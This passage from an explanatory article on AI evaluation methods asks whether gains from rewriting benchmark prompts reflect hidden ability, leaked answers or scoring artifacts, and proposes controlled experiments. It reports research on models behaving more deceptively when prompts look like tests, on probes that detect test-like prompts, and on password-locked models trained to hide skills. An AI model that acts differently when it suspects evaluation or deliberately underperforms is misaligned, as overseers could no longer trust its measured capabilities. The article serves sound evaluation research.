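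| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe was almost as good at memorizing random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which probes for one task scored at least 99.97 percent and the control probes stayed at 50 percent, no better than guessing.

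Control tasks are also flawed, because a control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random model.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations. The model may not use it to answer.

### When the object is "the keys"

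*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how easily a pattern in the activations can look like a cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". Each sentence used one of eight objects, including a drink, a book and the keys.

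GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys but on only 19 of the other 255. Accuracy therefore fell from 92.5 to 6.7 percent when the object was keys, although the object has no bearing on who received it. In each of five random sets of sentences, the failure rate for keys was between 75 and 93 percent.

To look for the cause, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Of the 24,576 features, the one most strongly associated with failure was about 56 times as active on sentences where GPT-2 failed as on those where it succeeded. This feature had been automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". An obvious explanation was that GPT-2 had represented the keys in the sentences as encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name.

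Three checks failed to support it:

- Removing the feature from the activations lowered accuracy on the keys sentences from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, a difference of one sentence. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen.
- A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 features.
- The feature ranked first in only one of the five random sets.

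The cause could still involve several features together, or an earlier layer. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring program, which counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the expected name. "The keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the house", which would count as a failure. Comparing the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" would show whether GPT-2 still preferred the right name.

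### Rewriting until a probe's score rises

Researchers have also used a probe to choose rewrites. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They used an existing probe trained on a Llama model's activations to separate test-like prompts from ones that resemble real use (deployment). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven rewrites of each of 371 role-play prompts, and the researchers kept the rewrite with the most deployment-like score, or the original if no rewrite beat it.

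The probe classed 26.4 percent of the resulting prompts as deployment-like, compared with 14.8 percent of the originals and 15.1 percent of the random rewrites. But the same probe was also used to choose which rewrites to keep, while the random rewrites were not selected this way. A fairer control would make seven random rewrites of each prompt and keep the one the probe scored highest.

Behavior changed much more than the scores did. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts looking less like tests, but the rewrites they print also changed the task. In one original prompt, Claude played an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame. When the manager asked what went wrong, Claude gave a false excuse, in character. In the rewrite, a user who had missed a deadline asked for advice on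 what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty. Playing a liar and giving advice are different tasks, so the change in Claude's answers doesn't show that it became more honest.

They also found that, in the larger models, prompts with bigger increases in probe score tended to show bigger drops in deception. A rewrite that more thoroughly changes role-play into a request for advice could produce both. A probe's score can't establish that a rewrite preserved the meaning, so people still have to compare the original and rewritten tasks.

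### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because researchers can see what the change does. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used this method to follow an ability as it developed. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could draw small blue ones. These models take numbers for size and color as input instead of text.

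At various points in training, the researchers tried an ordinary request and two alternatives. One added or subtracted the components that represent particular concepts inside the model, such as "blue". The other exaggerated the input, asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both alternatives produced small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary requests succeeded only after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never succeeded in others.

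The same interventions didn't work before the 6,000-step mark, so something in the model must have changed. This is evidence that the interventions didn't supply the ability themselves, the way a long enough prompt can supply a method. The exaggerated request is close to prompt rewriting, since it changes only the input.

Park and colleagues partly replicated the result on photographs of faces. After two million training steps, one model couldn't produce women in hats from an ordinary prompt, but it could when the researchers altered its activations. The experiments show that an ability can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out. Because these are simple image models, the experiments don't show how often this happens in language models.

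Two prompts that both succeed may still work in different ways. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with worked examples, such as Japan paired with Tokyo. For each type of prompt, they identified the 20 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to success. The two sets shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-weight ones.

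They then averaged the output of these heads into a list of numbers and added it to the activations of a model that had received no instructions. The lists taken from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. Adding both the instruction list and the example list usually worked better than adding either alone, although for some models adding one list twice worked about as well.

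Davidson and colleagues found that the most important attention heads were nearly the same for short and long instructions for the same task. A rewrite that only changes the wording may therefore use much the same parts of the model as the original, while one that adds worked examples could succeed by using different parts. However, they studied simple tasks and acknowledge that another method might find a representation shared by instructions and examples.

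### Copying activations from the rewrite

The most direct internal test of a rewrite uses two runs of the same solver, a method called activation patching:

1. Run the solver on the rewritten question and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on the original question, and replace the activations at the matching place with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the answer changes.

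Flips are natural cases to test. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested similar cases, in which a model met a prompt's requirement only with its reasoning mode on, or only with it off. It copied activations from the successful run into the failed one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) applied the method to hidden constraints in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. In a widely shared example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers used 100 such scenarios, each in four versions: the original, one with the constraint stated, one with a neutral sentence of similar length instead (the control rewrite), and one in which the constraint no longer applied. Across 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 29 points higher with the constraint stated than with the neutral sentence.

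Researchers trained probes in two open models to tell the original prompts from versions without the constraint. They then copied the last token's activations from the version that stated the constraint into the run on the original, and measured how much this changed the gap between the right answer and the tempting one.

| Solver | Probe accuracy | Change in the gap after copying |
|---|---|---|
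| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | +6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.0% | −0.07 |

The change multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information about the constraint, and that these failures occur because they don't use it.

The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The two versions of each scenario differ in wording, so a probe might detect phrases that often appear when the constraint is absent. The copying experiment can't resolve this, because the copied activations come from a prompt that states the constraint. It shows that Qwen3-14B can use the constraint when it is supplied, but not that the original question had already activated a representation of it.

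The failed activation copy in GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. Stating the constraint in words helped that model 25 points more than the neutral sentence did, so it can use the information. The copied activations came from one token at one layer, and the relevant information may have been elsewhere.

### When the copy contains the answer

Activation patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. By the time the solver reaches the last token of a rewritten pen question, its later layers may already encode 4 as the answer. Copying those activations would make the original run answer 4 too, even if nothing about "exactly 28" had carried over. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) left out the final layer because copying the answer token's activations there comes close to reading out the other run's answer. Copying too early is also a problem because, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved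 Targets* (2026) points out, replacing early activations at the words that differ is nearly the same as replacing the words.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math problems. The model solved 84.6 percent of them when it reasoned step by step and 8.7 percent when it had to answer at once. The researchers then copied activations from single tokens of the reasoning into the immediate-answer run. On 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one of these copies produced the right answer.

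That figure comes from oracle selection among nearly 3,000 attempts per problem, since a typical solution has about 180 tokens and the researchers tried each at 16 layers. A single copy succeeded between 20 and 31 percent of the time, depending on layer depth. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful copies with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7 percent still gave the right answer, so some copies worked just by disturbing the model.

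When copied activations led the model to write out full reasoning, its answer was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent when it gave only an answer. The published rates imply that bare answers made up about a tenth of the successes when the activations came from the first quarter of the reasoning, and about a third when they came from the last quarter. Later activations therefore seem more likely to carry a finished answer. Activations from early in the reasoning mostly restarted the reasoning that the prompt had told the model to skip.

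In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined many activations for each question. They averaged those that had produced the right answer when copied, then subtracted half the average of those that had not:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Turning Llama-3.1-8B's last hidden state toward d before it answered raised its average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent. The model reached 69 percent when it used step-by-step reasoning instead.

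However, sorting the activations into the two groups required the answer key. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", the successful activations are the ones that made the model answer "no", and their average may contain little more than that answer. On math problems, the model still wrote out short calculations, so the method did more than supply the answer there. But when Mehrafarin and Konstas used one average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent. Predicting the direction from the question alone didn't help either. The gain depended on information specific to each question, which they could get only by knowing its answer.

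Researchers can test whether copied activations carry an answer or a reading of the question by taking them from a question with a different answer. Suppose a solver answers 3 to Dana's original question. Researchers could copy in activations from a clear question about exactly 38 pens, whose right answer is 5 (two packs of 10 and three packs of 6).

| Answer about the 28 pens after copying | What the copied activations probably carried |
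|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing that changed the reading |
| 4 | The requirement to have no spare pens |
| 5 | The answer to the other question |

An exact repeat of the original question, which can raise accuracy by itself, would be another useful source because it adds no clarification.

Even a result of 4 wouldn't show that the rewrite was fair. If the rewriter leaks a hint from the answer key, or works out that a series runs from 102 to 198, copying the solver's activations can carry that information into the original run. Researchers need to check a rewrite for leaks and for reasoning the rewriter did on the solver's behalf before they copy activations from it.

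## Which experiment would tell the explanations apart?

Hiding the answer key from the rewriter prevents it from leaking answers from the key, but the rewriter could still do part of the reasoning. A control rewrite measures the effect of changing the text by itself, but not the effect of familiar phrasing. Researchers have mostly used one or two of these controls at a time, on different questions and solvers, so we can't combine their results to explain a single gain.

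The proposed design below uses the controls together. A small team could run the main part with ordinary paid access to a few models.

### Six versions of each question

The solver answers six versions of every question, with the same instructions, token limit and reasoning mode each time. Only the text of the question changes.

| Version | Who writes it | How the pen question changes |
|---|---|---|
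| Original | The benchmark's authors | Dana wants 28 pens. A shop sells them in packs of 6 and packs of 10. What is the fewest packs she can buy? |
| Control | A stronger model | Dana wants 28 pens *for use in her office*. |
| Familiar but unclear | A stronger model | Dana needs 28 pens. Pens come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. How many packs should she buy? |
| Clarified by the solver | The solver, in a separate call | Dana wants 28 pens *with no pens left over*, or *at least* 28 pens, depending on how the solver reads the question |
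| Clarified by a stronger model | A stronger model | The same choice, made by the stronger model |
| Clarified with the answer in view | The same stronger model, given the answer key | Dana wants 28 pens *with no pens left over*, because the key has 4 |

The stronger model clarifies each question twice, using prompts that are identical except that only one includes the answer. Comparing the two results shows how much the gain depends on the rewriter seeing the answer. Comparing the solver's own clarifications with the stronger model's shows how much the gain depends on the rewriter's ability. The control adds about as many words as the clarification but leaves open whether Dana minds having spare pens.

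### Three sets of questions

The team needs published questions, because researchers usually report gains on those, and new ones, which the solver can't have memorized. A short program can generate pack problems with new numbers and work out the answer under each reading. It should keep only problems where the two answers differ. This would exclude the question about 44 bolts in boxes of 8 and 12, since four boxes is correct whether or not spare bolts are allowed.

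Generating the questions with a program is safer than generating them with the model that does the rewriting. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, found that machine-written text had a large effect on a benchmark for finding differently worded copies of a math problem. They trained two models in the same way on 6,145 examples each. One learned from pairs of problems that a language model had written with the benchmark's own prompt, and the other from pairs that algebra software had verified. The first model led by 45 points on the benchmark's easiest level, but by less than 10 on problems that people had printed in two languages. Training on pairs that a language model wrote with unrelated prompts recovered half to two thirds of the 45 points.

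The third set contains reversed-answer questions, where a changed detail makes the usual answer wrong, like the one about a teacher buying pens for 28 pupils. The team can follow Jiang and Zhai, who used equal numbers of questions for each combination of correct answer and question direction.

### Decisions to make before the first run

The team should mark each answer separately by the benchmark's usual rule, by whether it means the same as the answer in the key, and by whether it is correct under any reasonable reading. It should also count the responses that the token limit cut off.

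Each rewriter produces one version of each question, and the team stores every version before the solver answers anything. If a checker rejects a rewrite, the solver gets the original question instead, and the result still counts toward the average. Dropping these questions would limit the average to those that were easy to rewrite.

The solver answers every version five times. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from their varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers therefore makes the comparison much more precise. But the five answers to a question can't be counted as five independent questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, handles a similar problem by treating six paraphrases of a question as a single statistical unit.

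Kaplan's results are also a reason to run the experiment with the solver's reasoning mode both on and off. With reasoning on, one model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful gave answers that looked as well behaved as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A rewriting experiment in only one mode could miss such a difference.

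With 630 questions in each set, six versions and five runs, the solver produces 56,700 answers per reasoning mode. If answers average 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, each mode costs about $280. Paying people to check the rewrites will probably cost more.

Because these experiments are so easy to run, a team can try many setups and report only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number, in 2,430 reasonable setups. Depending on the setup, a researcher could have concluded that models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or show the reverse effect.

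Vaccaro recommends publishing in advance the hypotheses, exact prompts, model versions, scoring and rules for excluding answers, along with the number of prompts tried in pilot tests. The preregistration in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also included a rule that any recorded deviation would downgrade every claim to "descriptive only", and the researchers applied it when they had to deviate. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterward, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't out yet.

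Two of Kaplan's calibration checks would take little work. The team can compare two runs of the original questions, which should show no gain. It can also write the correct answer into 5, 10 and 20 percent of the control rewrites and see whether the measured gain rises with that percentage. If it doesn't, the experiment is unlikely to detect subtler leaks.

### What each source of a gain predicts

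The table's baseline is the gain on published questions when the rewriter sees the answer and the team uses the benchmark's usual scoring. Each row changes one thing from that baseline, and each column covers the case where a single source produced the whole gain.

| Change | Scoring rule | Chance | Repaired question | Leaked answer | Rewriter's reasoning | Familiar wording | Latent capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
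| Score by meaning | Gone | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Accept any reasonable reading | Gone | Gone | Gone | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Hide the answer from the rewriter | Stays | Gone | Shrinks | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Have the solver rewrite, without the answer | Stays | Gone | Shrinks | Gone | Shrinks | Stays | May shrink |
| Use the control rewrite | May stay | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Mostly gone |
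| Use the familiar but unclear version | May stay | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Stays | Mostly gone |
| Use new questions | Stays | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| Use reversed-answer questions | Stays | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stays | Can become a loss | Stays |

Chance drops out everywhere because the team fixes the rewrites in advance and averages repeated answers, though a small random error always remains.

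Latent capability and the rewriter's reasoning are the hardest explanations to separate, since their columns are nearly identical. If the solver's own rewrites help as much as the stronger model's, the gain can't depend on a more able rewriter. If they don't help, the solver may have needed the stronger model to do part of the reasoning, or it may have been able to use a clearer question but not write one. Replacing each intermediate result in the stronger model's rewrites with a description of how to find it would help distinguish these two possibilities. Rewriting also gives the solver extra thinking time, so the team should allow it as many tokens to answer the original question as it gets to rewrite and answer.

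A repaired question is also hard to distinguish from a leaked answer when the rewriter used the answer key only to choose between readings of the question. Under either explanation, the gain shrinks if graders accept answers to every reasonable reading, or if the rewriter can't see the key. Giving the rewriter a plausible false answer is a better test of whether its choice of reading came from the key.

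The effect of familiar wording can also be hard to distinguish from latent capability if a particular phrase triggers a general method. Testing several clear wordings would help separate the two. With an open model, researchers could also copy activations between versions of the prompt to see whether the clarified reading carries over.

### Dividing a 24-point gain

To see how the team could divide the gain, suppose accuracy on the published questions rises from 40 to 64 percent when the rewriter sees the answer.

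| Step | Remaining gain | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring, rewriter sees the answer | 24 | |
| Score by meaning | 20 | 4 |
| Hide the answer from the rewriter | 11 | 9 |
| Subtract the gain from the control rewrite | 8 | 3 |

The last 8 points could come from repaired questions, the rewriter's reasoning, familiar wording or latent capability. The other conditions can help separate these explanations. For example, if part of the gain disappears when the team accepts both readings of the pen question, that part probably came from repairing the question.

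Reporting 8 points as the size of the latent capability, or even as an upper limit, would be a mistake. Part of the 3 points from the control could reflect an ability that the solver shows only when it has more text to process. Some of the 9 points might come from legitimate clarifications that the rewriter could no longer make once it had to guess the intended reading.

The shares can also depend on the order of the steps. A rewriter that sees "4" in the key might ask for a digit, which helps with a rigid scoring program, while a rewriter without the key would do this less often. The four combinations could give these gains:

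| | Rewriter sees the answer | Rewriter doesn't see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual scoring** | 24 | 13 |
| **Scoring by meaning** | 20 | 11 |

Starting with the scoring removes 4 points, and hiding the answer then removes 9. Starting with the answer removes 11 points, and changing the scoring then removes only 2. Both orders end at 11, but they assign different shares to the same causes. The size of the interaction is

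24 − 20 − 13 + 11 = 2 points

These 2 points appear only when both causes are present, so neither cause accounts for them alone. The team could average over the two orders, which gives 3 points to the scoring and 10 to the answer. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. But the average is only a convention, and readers can learn more from the four original figures.

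This happened in Majurski and Matuszek's study, where a 13-point gain from rewriting shrank to 8.75 points when solvers saw the answer-free passage with both versions of the question. Either figure is a fair measure of how much rewriting helped, so researchers should report which comparison they made.

### How many questions the team needs

A study that is too small can miss a real gain. For McNemar's test, *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

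n = [z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²)]² / d²

Here p is the share of questions that flip in either direction and d is the net gain. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means that the test would detect a gain of size d in four out of five experiments. If 20 percent of questions flip and the net gain is 5 points,

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.0025)]² / 0.0025 ≈ 625

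With rounding up, the exact figure is 626. The team would expect about 78 flips from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. Smaller gains or more flips require more questions:

| Questions that flip | Net gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 243 |
| 20% | 5 points | 626 |
| 33% | 5 points | 1,034 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,742 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,923 |

So 630 questions per set are enough to detect a 5-point gain but not the 3 points from the control or the 2-point interaction. Even the 8-point gain would be uncertain. If 20 percent of answers flipped between the control and the clarified version, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 11 points. A result of no gain would be uncertain too. If the solver's own rewrites gained 1 point, the true gain could still be as high as 4 or 5, and the team should report that limit.

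These figures assume a single run. McNemar's test takes one result per question and wording, so with five runs the team should instead compare each question's average scores across wordings. If half of the variation comes from answers that change between runs, five runs reduce the number of questions needed from 626 to about 375, so 626 is a cautious choice.

Testing many pairs of conditions increases the risk of a false alarm. If the team plans five comparisons and requires a p-value below 0.01 for each, it needs 932 questions instead of 626. The *evalci* library includes corrections for this. When its developers applied one to a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead analyzes all the scores in one statistical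 model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The method is meant for comparing solvers, but it would also work for comparing six wordings of the same questions.

### Models whose training is known

Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models can check whether such a model learned a skill, so the team can't confirm that the design gives the right answer with these models. But the team can test the design on small models if it already knows whether each one learned the skill.

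Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) show in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that this is practical. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem combined a chain of operations with a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so they could control exactly how often each setting appeared in the training data before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skills to a setting, even on problems with 20 operations, if that setting made up at least 1 percent of the earlier data, but not if it made up 0 or 0.1 percent. They didn't study rewriting, but the same kind of model could serve as a solver in the proposed design.

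Researchers can also hide a skill on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Such a model certainly has the skill, but a prompt without the password won't show it.

For the pen problem, a clear question could take the place of the password. The team would train three small models and give them all the same rewrites:

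| What the model learned | Expected effect of a fair clarification |
|---|---|
| To solve pack problems if the question is clear, and to imitate a weak model if it isn't | A large gain in many clear wordings and with new numbers |
| To give the usual answers to common exercises, without a general method | A gain only when the new wording resembles those exercises |
| Arithmetic, but nothing about packs | Little or no gain |

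If the third model improves a lot, the rewrites must be supplying an answer or a method. If the design indicates a latent capability in the second model, we can't rely on it to detect one in a commercial model. The training should use several clear wordings and leave others out, or the first model might respond only to a particular phrase.

Greenblatt and colleagues also revealed hidden skills by training the model a little more on good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though exam questions took a few hundred. If the solver is an open model, the team could check whether training it on a few examples produces the same gain as rewriting the prompts. A matching gain would support a claim of latent capability, but failing to find one would be weak evidence against it.

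Success with small models would show that the design can identify a hidden skill, but not how often large models have one.

### The differential boost test

Schools have a similar problem when they change an exam for some students. Extra time may let a student with a disability show what they know, or it may make the exam easier for anyone. Researchers therefore test the change on students who need it and students who don't. If the change removes an obstacle, the students who face that obstacle should gain more than the others, a pattern called differential boost.

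The original, stricter version of this test, the interaction hypothesis, required that other students not gain at all. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) used it as a criterion for judging the research. A few studies met that standard. In one, 422 eighth graders took a science test, and some received a dictionary of the words in it. The dictionary helped students who were still learning English and made no significant difference to the rest.

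That result was unusual. Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed about 40 studies in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* and found that accommodations usually helped all students, but helped the intended group more. They proposed accepting this weaker pattern, because a gain for all students may mean the standard exam was too strict. A tight time limit, for example, can hold back students without disabilities too.

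They also describe a misleading case in which a math test in simpler English narrowed the gap between students learning English and other students, but mainly because the other students did worse. The team should therefore report the gain in each group as well as the difference.

To use this test on a solver, the team first has to find out which questions the obstacle affects. It can ask the solver to explain what each question requires, and then sort the questions it tends to get wrong into those it misread and those it understood but found difficult. These invented figures show what could happen if both groups start at 30 percent:

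| Version | Accuracy on misread questions | Accuracy on difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% |
| Control rewrite | 32% | 32% |
| Rewrite that only clarifies | 75% | 32% |
| Rewrite that also gives away part of the solution | 80% | 65% |

A clarification should do little for solvers that already understood the question, while a hint should help both those solvers and the ones that misunderstood it. The two groups need equal starting scores because a group that starts at 95 percent has almost no room to improve, which could make the rewrite seem to help the other group more.

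The team also needs to measure the starting scores in separate runs from the ones it used to sort the questions. If it picks questions the solver got wrong by chance, the solver's scores on many of them will rise on the next try without any change in wording.

The same rewrite may pass the test for some solvers and fail it for others. *Special Education Report Roundup* (Samuels, 2010) describes a study in which reading an exam aloud seemed fair for younger students with disabilities but may have given older ones an unfair advantage. A rewriter that copies a question's intended meaning from the answer key would pass, since it helps only with misread questions. The team should therefore use this test on rewrites by a model that hasn't seen the key.

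### Checking that the task stayed the same

All of these comparisons assume that the rewrites preserve the task. Checking thousands of rewrites by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, but the model's approval can be weaker evidence than it seems.

The definition of "equivalent" may be too loose. In *Harder Is Better* (2026), OpenAI's o3 approved 97 to 99 percent of reworded math problems, but it checked only whether both versions led to the same final answer. A rewrite that states the answer would pass that check. The judge in the proposed design should check separately for changed facts, added assumptions, intermediate results and hints.

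A judge can also miss errors or be too lenient. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered questions. It agreed with human experts on 94 percent of a sample, so the count may be accurate, but if nearly every question is fine, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people most of the time. Habibullah and colleagues' first judge kept 95.8 percent of the generated pairs, while a second judge, from another company, accepted only 86 percent of the pairs that were supposed to match.

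Rewrites that turn text into formal statements or symbols are harder to judge than some other kinds. *ReForm* (2025) reports that models had an error rate of 14 percent when checking whether a formal mathematical statement meant the same as the original text. In one of the benchmarks, 38.5 percent of the statements written by people contained errors. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators judged rewrites that turned stories into symbols, and their agreement, adjusted for chance, was low (kappa = 0.34). They attribute the low figure to the small number of illegal rewrites, but it still gives little assurance that the two annotators would reject the same ones.

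Even a few bad rewrites matter when the effect is small. Rewrites that damaged the question may explain the small losses on reworded MMLU questions, and a few rewrites that added undetected hints could produce a small gain.

The team should therefore have people check a random sample from each version, without knowing which rewriter produced it or how the solver answered. The checkers should answer both wordings before comparing them, since a changed task is easier to notice after trying to solve it. If they find no errors in 100 rewrites, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so a claim about a 2-point gain would need a much larger sample.
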